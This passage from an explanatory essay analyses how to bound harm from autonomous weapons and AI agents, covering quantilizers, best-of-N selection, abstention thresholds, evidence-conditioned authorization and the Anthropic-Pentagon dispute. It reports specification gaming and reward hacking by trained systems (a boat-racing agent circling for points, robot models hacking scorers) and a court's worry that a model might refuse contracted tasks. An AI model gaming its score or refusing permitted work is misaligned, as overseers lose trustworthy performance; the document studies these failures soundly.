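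The people who write the list of options take on much of the judgement. If they leave out a telephone call, the model can't suggest one, however well it reasons. If a targeting aid only has to decide whether a vehicle is military, its answer won't take account of who is standing next to it. The people writing the list have more time to think than an officer in the middle of an attack, which is a good reason to use one, but they know less about the situation in which it will be used. They can add "none of these" as an option, which sends the hardest cases back to a person.

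### Sampling from trusted actions

People can't list every option for a system that plans whole attacks, because each plan combines a route, a time, an aim point and a weapon. Software could score the possible plans and choose the highest-scoring one, but that plan may be the one whose score is most wrong. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the example of software that learned to play a boat-racing game. It got the highest score by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race.

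Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative called the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced and summarized. A quantilizer works in four steps:

1. Take a trusted distribution of actions, meaning a set of actions with a probability for each. It could be the plans that experienced officers have made in similar situations, weighted by how often they made them.
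2. Score every action for usefulness and rank them.
3. Keep only the best-scoring fraction *q* of the probability.
4. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, in the same proportions as before.

With 10,000 equally likely plans and *q* = 0.1, the system keeps the best 1,000 and picks one of them at random. At *q* = 1 it imitates the officers, and as *q* approaches zero it takes the top plan.

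Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Throwing away 90% of the probability and scaling the rest back up to 100% makes each remaining action ten times as likely, or 1/*q* times in general. An action that straddles the cut-off gets less, and the discarded ones get nothing. So for every action,

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*

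Now let *c*(*a*) be the expected harm from action *a*, which is never below zero. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. If the officers' plans cause 0.0001 expected deaths per decision and *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer causes at most 0.001, the level the authority was willing to tolerate for the loitering weapon.

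The quantilizer can reach the bound. Suppose one of the 10,000 plans would kill one person, the rest are harmless, and a flaw in the score ranks the lethal plan first. Software that always takes the top plan would kill someone every time, while the quantilizer would pick the lethal plan on average once in 1,000 decisions.

A quantilizer's bound on harm holds however the score is changed, so nobody has to know which plan is lethal or what is wrong with the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A quantilizer has much of the appeal of the containment argument, but it requires evidence about the trusted distribution.

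### What the bound depends on

To keep the quantilizer's expected harm within *T*, the trusted distribution's expected harm must be no more than *qT*. By the same reasoning as for weapon trials, showing this takes 3*H*/(*qT*) past decisions, none of them harmful. If the worst harm *H* is 20 deaths, *T* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.1, that is 600,000 decisions, compared with 60,000 trials if testers examined the system directly. An army may already have some of this data, but it is unlikely to have records of 600,000 comparable decisions and their outcomes.

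Engineers would probably have to train a model to predict what officers would do, and the bound would then apply to the model's predictions rather than to the officers' actual behaviour. Suppose the model wrongly assigns a total probability of 1% to actions that no officer would take, and those actions get the highest scores. The table shows the result for three values of *q*.

| *q* | Most expected deaths per decision, if the distribution is sound | Choices no officer would make, if 1% of it is wrong |
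|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |

A commander who wants better plans than the officers' has a reason to lower *q*, but lowering it weakens the guarantee in proportion. *Embedded Agency* describes *q* as a knob that seems to improve performance while it increases risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the last row, every choice comes from the model's mistakes.

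Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found a related problem with a common way of training language models, in which a model is penalized for moving away from a base model that only predicts. They prove that this penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced system when the base model predicts trusted behaviour. The proof doesn't transfer directly to quantilizers, because the penalty limits the average departure from the base model, whereas a quantilizer limits each action separately. They say that the systems of 2024 were too weak to show this failure exactly, though an experiment with a language model suggested that it could matter in practice.

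The bound also applies only to each decision separately. Suppose officers destroy each of the town's two bridges in 1% of cases, independently, and so destroy both in 1 case in 10,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could destroy each bridge in 10% of cases and both in 1 in 100, which is 100 times as often as the officers do. For *m* separate decisions, the factor can be as high as 1/*q*ᵐ. Engineers could limit the factor to 1/*q* by applying the method to a whole day's plan at once, but they would then need a trusted distribution of day-long plans.

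*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) adapts the quantilizer to software that moves between states, some of which give falsely high scores. The software moves at random until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those that scored above a cut-off and stays there. Its average loss over time is small if few states give false scores. This may suit a simulation, but a weapon can't try every state, because some of them are the disasters the method is supposed to avoid.

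Finally, the bound counts harm but not benefits. Suppose officers' decisions each cause 0.1 deaths on average but save 0.5 lives, partly because officers habitually radio the neighbouring unit before they fire. If the score doesn't reward the radio call, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could drop the habit and cause up to one death per decision. Carey proves that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the score may badly overrate an action but can underrate it only by a limited amount. If the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only imitating the trusted people carries a guarantee. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results, as decisions in war often do.

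### Quantilizers in practice

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from the real goal. In one, the goal was to drive a car to a finish line, but the score measured movement to the right, so software trained only on the score parked on the right-hand hill. Quantilizers beat score-trained software on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of human players, quantilizers with *q* = 0.01 did clearly better on a hopping-robot task but somewhat worse on the car task and on a pinball game, which was the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey points out that the tested software had only samples of human play to learn from and could only approximate a true quantilizer.

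Developers of language models already use best-of-*N* sampling, a cruder relative of the quantilizer. One model writes *N* answers, and a second model scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. No answer is more than *N* times as likely as in a single attempt, so *N* = 10 gives the same tenfold bound. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, explain that a large *N* leads to answers that score highly but are poor. They propose a version that penalizes answers the original model would rarely give, and prove that its results don't get worse as *N* grows, provided the scores mostly agree with real preferences on typical answers.

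Results for models that control robots are less encouraging. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), software chose randomly among 75 candidate actions, favouring those with high scores. Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely, and the better settings raised that by about eight or nine percentage points. A very weak preference for high scores lost most of the gain, and no single setting was best on every measure. The paper calls the method a modest mitigation.

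No military use of a quantilizer seems to be documented. According to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, how to train one is an open problem. For now, the quantilizer is mainly useful here for showing that a limit on choice can have a guarantee that can be calculated, and how much someone has to know before the calculation applies.

### Holding back when unsure

An abstention rule limits when a system acts. The targeting software gives each proposal a confidence score. If the score falls below a threshold, the weapon abstains or hands the decision to an operator. The worst permitted harm stays the same, since the software can still misidentify a bus with a high confidence score, but mistakes may become much rarer.

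The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the target is real, *W* the harm of a wrong attack and *M* the harm of failing to attack a real target. Attacking does less expected harm when (1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*, which is the same as

*p* > *W*/(*W* + *M*)

If a commander considers hitting a bus 99 times as bad as letting a tank escape, the loitering weapon should attack only if the probability that its target is a tank is above 99%. A missile battery may need a far lower threshold. Suppose an incoming missile would kill 40 people in a barracks. If the only other thing the object on the radar could be is a friendly jet with a crew of two, firing is better when the probability of a missile is above 2/42, or about 5%. If the alternative is an airliner with 200 people on board, the threshold rises to 200/240, or about 83%. Whoever sets the threshold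 therefore has to know what other aircraft may be in the area.

The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, which means that about 99 of every 100 proposals scored at 99% are correct. A monitor can check whether a score is above the threshold, but testers need trials to find out whether the scores are accurate. To show at 95% confidence that no more than one in 100 proposals above the threshold is wrong, they would need to check about 300 of them and find no errors.

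Even then the result applies only to a similar mix of vehicles. Suppose testers calibrated the software on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, so that a score of 99% meant odds of 99 to 1 that a vehicle was military. In the earlier kill box, with 10 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, the same camera evidence gives odds of 99 to 100, so the vehicle is slightly more likely to be civilian. The abstention rule would still allow the weapon to attack at that score.

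In air defence, people can die when a system abstains. The next table uses invented figures for a battery that tracks 100 missiles and 1,000 friendly aircraft over a campaign. Each missile it ignores kills three people on average, each aircraft has a crew of two, and every interceptor hits its target and kills anyone aboard.

| The battery fires above | Missiles let through | Aircraft shot down | Expected deaths |
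|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 90% | 13 | 1 | 41 |
| 99% | 33 | 0.1 | 99 |

The strictest threshold almost eliminates mistaken shots, but about four times as many people die with it as with the 50% threshold. A supplier who reported only the aircraft lost would rank the strictest threshold first.

Leaving the uncertain cases to an operator can lead to fewer expected deaths than any row in the table. Suppose the battery fires above 90%, ignores everything below 20% and leaves the rest, 11 missiles and 11 aircraft, to an operator. If the operator judges 80% of each correctly, expected deaths fall to 19. If the operator does no better than guessing, expected deaths are about 36. If the operator never answers in time and the battery holds fire, they are 41.

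Testers therefore have to measure how well operators handle these hard cases at the speed of a real attack. A missile 30 kilometres away and travelling at 750 metres a second arrives in 40 seconds. If the interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach it, the software and the operator share the remaining 25. If the software spends 20 of those trying to become more certain, the operator has five. An enemy who knows how the rule works can make this worse by sending 20 ambiguous decoys in the same minute, which gives the operator three seconds for each.

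## How much harm is tolerable, and what pushes limits outward

The loitering weapon needs 60,000 failure-free trials because its authority will accept an average of only one death per thousand flights. That standard is illustrative. A real authority would have to choose its own, and the choice depends heavily on what it compares the weapon with.

### Four standards of comparison

Suppose an enemy armoured column is approaching a town and a commander has four options. The table gives invented figures for the expected deaths under each option.

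| Option | Civilians the attack kills | Civilians the column kills later | Friendly aircrew lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Loitering weapons | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Unguided artillery | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| No attack | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Loitering weapons do much better than artillery. They do slightly worse than crewed aircraft if only civilians count, and equally well if a pilot's life counts the same as a civilian's. They also do better than not attacking, but only if the commander is right about what the column would do in the town, and that prediction is harder to test than a weapon. Someone who thinks machines should never choose whom to kill would reject these weapons whatever the table showed.

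The comparison also changes how much testing the weapon needs. Over a 20-flight mission, the weapons would match the aircrews' two civilian deaths at 0.1 deaths per flight, and the artillery's six at 0.3. If the worst permitted harm is the death of 20 people on a bus, *n* ≥ 3*H*/*T* then requires 600 trials for the aircrew comparison or 200 for the artillery comparison, instead of 60,000. A supplier who can choose the comparison can therefore greatly shorten the test programme.

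In the United States, several parties share the decision about how much harm is tolerable. Senior officials approve a new autonomous weapon, a commander judges whether the civilian harm from an attack would be excessive, and a supplier may refuse to sell for certain uses. Directive 3000.09 requires sufficient confidence in the weapon but sets no numerical threshold.

### Doing better than people

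The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a military robot needn't be perfect, only better than human soldiers. A robot feels no fear or anger, and it can hold its fire when unsure because it doesn't have to protect itself. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2013) makes the narrower legal argument that a ban based on speculation about future weapons would give up any uses that might harm fewer civilians than existing weapons do.

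Schmitt was replying to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on autonomous weapons. He expected these weapons to attack only targets that met set criteria, within an area chosen by people, and he dismissed the idea that they would "go rogue" as a Hollywood invention. This is reassuring about weapons breaching their limits, but a weapon that stays within them could still attack a bus that meets the criteria. Schmitt's legal test covers that case because he wants lawyers to judge each weapon and each use separately, which requires knowing how the weapon behaves.

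David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that these weapons could apply force more ethically than any other means, partly because hunger, stress and lack of sleep don't affect them. He also argues that because they can select targets, they are by definition not indiscriminate. That doesn't follow, because a weapon that attacked every red vehicle, military or civilian, would also be selecting targets.

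Comparing a machine's accuracy with people's requires an error rate for both, and the human rate is poorly known. Suppose an air force has investigated 1,500 attacks by aircrews and found three on the wrong vehicle, or one in 500. With so few mistakes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 2,400 to one in 170. A weapon that errs once in 1,000 attacks could be better or worse than the crews. Investigators also miss mistakes when nobody can reach the site, which makes the crews look more accurate than they are and sets an unfairly strict standard for the machine. Once the machine was in service, investigators would miss some of its mistakes for the same reason.

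The two rates also have to come from similar attacks. If crews turn back when they are unsure and the weapon's trials use only clear pictures, the rates measure different tasks. Even if the average rates are equal, the risks can differ, because many identical weapons may all make the same mistake on the same day.

Other opponents would reject the weapon even if it made fewer mistakes than any crew, because they believe a machine should never decide to kill a person. In the formula this sets *T* at zero, so no number of trials is enough, and only a weapon that can't kill anyone would pass. Deptula accepts that concerns about delegating such decisions are legitimate. Critics usually object that an absolute bar may lead to more deaths, as it would in the table if the commander had to use artillery instead. People who support the bar can accept those deaths without contradicting themselves. As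 Schmitt notes, the law already forbids biological weapons even against lawful targets.

### When tight limits remove the advantage

The loitering weapon's reach, speed and firepower make it both useful and dangerous. Suppose that, on average, it comes across a real armoured vehicle every 30 minutes of searching and a civilian vehicle it mistakes for one every 50 hours. It dives on the first match, and is lost if it finds nothing.

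| Flight limit | Chance of hitting an armoured vehicle | Chance of hitting a civilian one | Weapons needed per armoured vehicle | Civilian vehicles hit per 100 armoured ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 86% | 0.86% | 1.2 | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 39% | 0.39% | 2.5 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 15% | 0.15% | 6.5 | 1 |

A shorter flight makes each launch safer but doesn't change the last column, because it reduces correct and wrong attacks in the same proportion. If the commander still has to destroy 100 armoured vehicles, the shorter limit requires more launches, and the weapons still hit about one civilian vehicle. To improve the ratio of correct to wrong attacks, the commander has to send the weapon where there are fewer civilians, or engineers have to improve its recognition.

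With a five-minute limit, the commander would rarely launch the weapon unless someone had spotted a target. It would then be doing the job of an ordinary guided missile, which flies to a target a person has picked. Restricting the weapon to coordinates approved in advance has the same effect. A smaller warhead would still let the weapon search for targets, but it might not stop a tank.

The loitering weapon does better than the missile when a target appears only briefly. Suppose a rocket launcher drives out of a barn, fires and leaves within three minutes. A missile that needs one minute for a decision and four for the flight arrives two minutes too late, while a weapon already circling nearby might need only one minute. To cover a six-hour afternoon, the commander needs six weapons with a one-hour limit or 24 with a 15-minute limit. The total search time is six hours either way, so the expected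 number of mistakes is about the same if traffic is similar. The shorter limit gives the commander 24 chances to reconsider instead of six, and more recent information for each launch, but using four times as many weapons is an expensive way to get those benefits.

### The operational case for wider limits

Deptula argues for long flights because they give a weapon more time to observe a target before it attacks. This is a fair objection to a crude time limit, since a weapon with two minutes left may have to attack a doubtful target or lose it, while one with an hour left can keep watching. Designers could meet part of the objection by limiting how long a weapon may look for new targets and allowing extra time to watch one it has already found. But the extra time helps only if a longer look corrects the mistake, and software that has learned to confuse a certain kind of bus with a tank may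 still confuse them after an hour.

He argues that the side that finds and strikes targets faster achieves its aims sooner, which shortens the war and reduces casualties. He also expects large numbers of cheaper uncrewed aircraft to deter attacks. These benefits could be far larger than the harm from mistaken strikes, but they depend on how an enemy responds, which weapon trials cannot measure.

Deptula opposes bans and excessive restrictions because he thinks Russia and China would not follow them. He accepts human oversight designed into the weapons, and he thinks Directive 3000.09 already provides much of what critics want. An enemy that observes no limits may give a commander good reason to accept more risk, but the risk that the commander's own weapon will fail to recognize a bus stays the same.

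In one of his own examples, a tight limit increased what a force could do. When he commanded the coalition force patrolling northern Iraq's no-fly zone, Iraqi troops put anti-aircraft weapons next to sites that the law of war protects. Explosive bombs would have been unlawful there, so he ordered crews to drop inert bombs, which were accurate enough to destroy a weapon by impact alone.

### Pressure from jamming and competition

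In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both armies to let software do more. Ukraine's defence ministry claims that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between the start of 2026 and September, Hindustan Times reports. In tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells an add-on module for this from $150 and says it makes a drone two to five times as likely to hit.

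The ministry gives no starting number, so a tenfold rise could be large or small. Its figure also covers guidance, not choice of target, and the ministry says a person still decides to use the technology. The figure is therefore good evidence that software is taking over the last part of the flight, but not that Ukraine has let drones choose what to attack. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia is better evidence of drones being allowed to choose targets.

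An army can get around jamming without onboard targeting. Russia was the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect, and it later added networks in which drones relay one another's signals. Both methods keep a person in control, but onboard targeting has the advantage of needing neither a cable nor other drones to relay signals.

Once a drone has a computer and camera on board, its limits may exist only in software. Hindustan Times points out that a drone that follows a person's choice can carry the same equipment as one that makes its own. The US Air Force's new YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside fighters, has switched between two companies' autonomy software in mid-flight. This makes it easy to load new tactics, but the software choosing within an aircraft's limits can also change while the limits stay the same, and trials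 of one company's software are weak evidence of how the other's will behave.

American doctrine is moving in the same direction, at least in its plans. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The guidance describes an expected shift from systems in which a person initiates each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war and enemies' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". These passages are in a chapter about the future and don't authorize any weapon. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

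### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can set limits too, and in 2026 Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court over its right to do so. According to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026), the dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude models for an internal platform. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and building autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon asked for wording that allowed "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes a court petition in which the company says it agreed to drop every restriction except those two.

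Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons for different reasons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called such surveillance incompatible with democratic values. His objection to the weapons was mainly about reliability. He wrote that they may prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable and that the department had not accepted. A developer is well placed to know its models' weaknesses, but the statement gives no error rates and no standard of reliability at which the company would change its position.

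The government's case was about who has authority over military operations. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department as saying that the military needs full access to any model it builds into sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". In a supporting brief, described in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute argues that a supplier able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, so the dispute was less about a planned weapon than about who could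 prohibit one.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to label the company a supply-chain risk (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). According to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), Anthropic received the label because it refused to authorize the two uses. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei said the label affects customers only when they use Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

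The courts have reached different results under different laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, called the Pentagon's action "illegal and baseless". In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

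The Washington majority, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), treated a supplier's limits as a possible source of harm. The judges noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that the company might design the model to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed under the contract. They did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why. A model that refuses a task during an operation could cause harm by omission. To rule that out, the buyer would need behavioural evidence of when the model refuses.

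"All lawful uses" makes the law the outer limit of what the software may do, and no run-time monitor can check an action against the law as it can check coordinates. Deleting a restriction from a contract would remove one of the few limits maintained by someone outside the chain of command, though it would not by itself let a model fire anything, because the Pentagon still has its own rules, including Directive 3000.09. Anthropic kept its limit and lost the work. Amodei says the department will contract only with companies that accept any lawful use. If enough of Anthropic's competitors accept those terms, the restriction will disappear from the Pentagon's software anyway.

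### Limits that held or tightened

Limits can hold or even tighten during a war. In July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on houses to reduce civilian deaths, even though fighting was increasing. He believed killing civilians was losing NATO the support it needed to win. Deptula also used inert bombs to stay within a legal limit that an enemy was exploiting.

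The Pentagon's revised targeting guidance has a chapter on AI and new material on reducing civilian harm. It came a few weeks after the department announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, though it is unclear whether the guidance reflects lessons from that war. Ukraine says a person still decides, which would be another case of a limit holding, but outsiders cannot check this.

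The Afghan and Iraqi cases suggest that limits do not always move outward. In both, a commander had his own reason to keep the limit, and the people who carried out the order could understand that reason. Neither case shows that an army would keep a limit on software after an enemy had dropped its own.

### Authority that depends on evidence

Instead of arguing over a fixed envelope, an army could let it grow and shrink with the evidence. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, a paper from November, sets out a detailed version for software agents:

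1. A responsible person or organization sets a ceiling that the agent's authority can never exceed.
2. The control system records the evidence that supports the agent's authority, and the conditions in which each piece applies.
3. When the agent or its surroundings change, the control system works out which evidence still counts. Evidence must be both valid and applicable to the current situation.
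4. A written policy converts the claims that this evidence supports into current permissions.
5. Every change in permissions gets a new version number, and a gate rejects any action approved under an old one.

The distinction in the third step is useful for weapons. For example, summer trials of the loitering weapon are still valid in January but don't apply over snow, so the weapon would lose authority even though nobody had changed it or found a fault. In Shajari's example of the last step, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41 of its permissions. While the order waits in a queue, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and creates version 42, so the gate rejects the order.

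Shajari tested a prototype on scenarios with a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored authority as the evidence changed, and rejected outdated orders. He claims only that it worked in this one domain, not that it prevents harm in general.

The weapon's authority could also grow with its record. Since *n* ≥ 3*H*/*T* means *H* ≤ *nT*/3, after *n* flights without a harmful choice its limits could be widened until the worst possible outcome is *nT*/3 deaths. With *T* at 0.001, it would carry no live warhead near people until it had made 3,000 such flights. It could then risk one death, and after 60,000 flights, 20. This method works much better for extending firepower than for adding new places. Flights with a small warhead are good evidence about a larger one because the software recognizes vehicles in the same way, but even a large number of flights over a desert is poor evidence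 about a town.

A weapon can also pass by luck. If ten suppliers each enter a weapon that is exactly on the borderline, with a 5% chance of a clean record, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In wartime, a flight may look clean because nobody inspected the wreckage, so the rule should count only flights whose results someone has checked.

Reducing authority is difficult in the field too. Shajari's gate can respond only to changes that the control system detects, and a commander can't send new permissions to a weapon that has no radio link. For an air-defence battery, losing authority may be more dangerous than keeping it. If smoke means the battery's test results no longer apply halfway through a missile attack, and the policy works as designed and stops it firing, people may die as a result.

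### The right to recommend

When the evidence lapses, an agent doesn't have to stop altogether. Shajari's trading agent might face lower limits, need a person's approval for each order, or only make recommendations, though even that may not be safe.

Suppose a targeting system makes 1,000 proposals a month and acts on them without approval. In the conditions its trials covered, 1% are wrong, so it causes 10 wrongful strikes a month. In winter the error rate rises to 10%, and the control system restricts it to recommending strikes. If officers approve 70% of the wrong proposals, as in the earlier example, crews carry out 70 wrongful strikes a month. That is fewer than the 100 the system would cause with full authority, but seven times as many as before the downgrade. To get back to 10, officers would have to reject at least nine in ten wrong proposals. They may be badly prepared to catch that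 many, because the system has been acting without them and they have had little practice.

Shajari leaves room for a stricter rule. In his scheme, the effects of giving information, such as disclosure and the use of resources, determine whether it needs control. An army could add the effect on the officer who reads the advice. A downgraded system might then pass on its pictures without a ranking or a score, or send warnings but no proposals to attack. Officers would need more time to work through the pictures, and they would lose some good proposals with the bad ones.

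The language model that advises a government in a crisis is already limited to making recommendations. If its test results didn't apply to an unfamiliar kind of crisis, restricting it to recommendations would change nothing. The policy would have to stop it from giving advice at all, just when ministers most wanted that advice.
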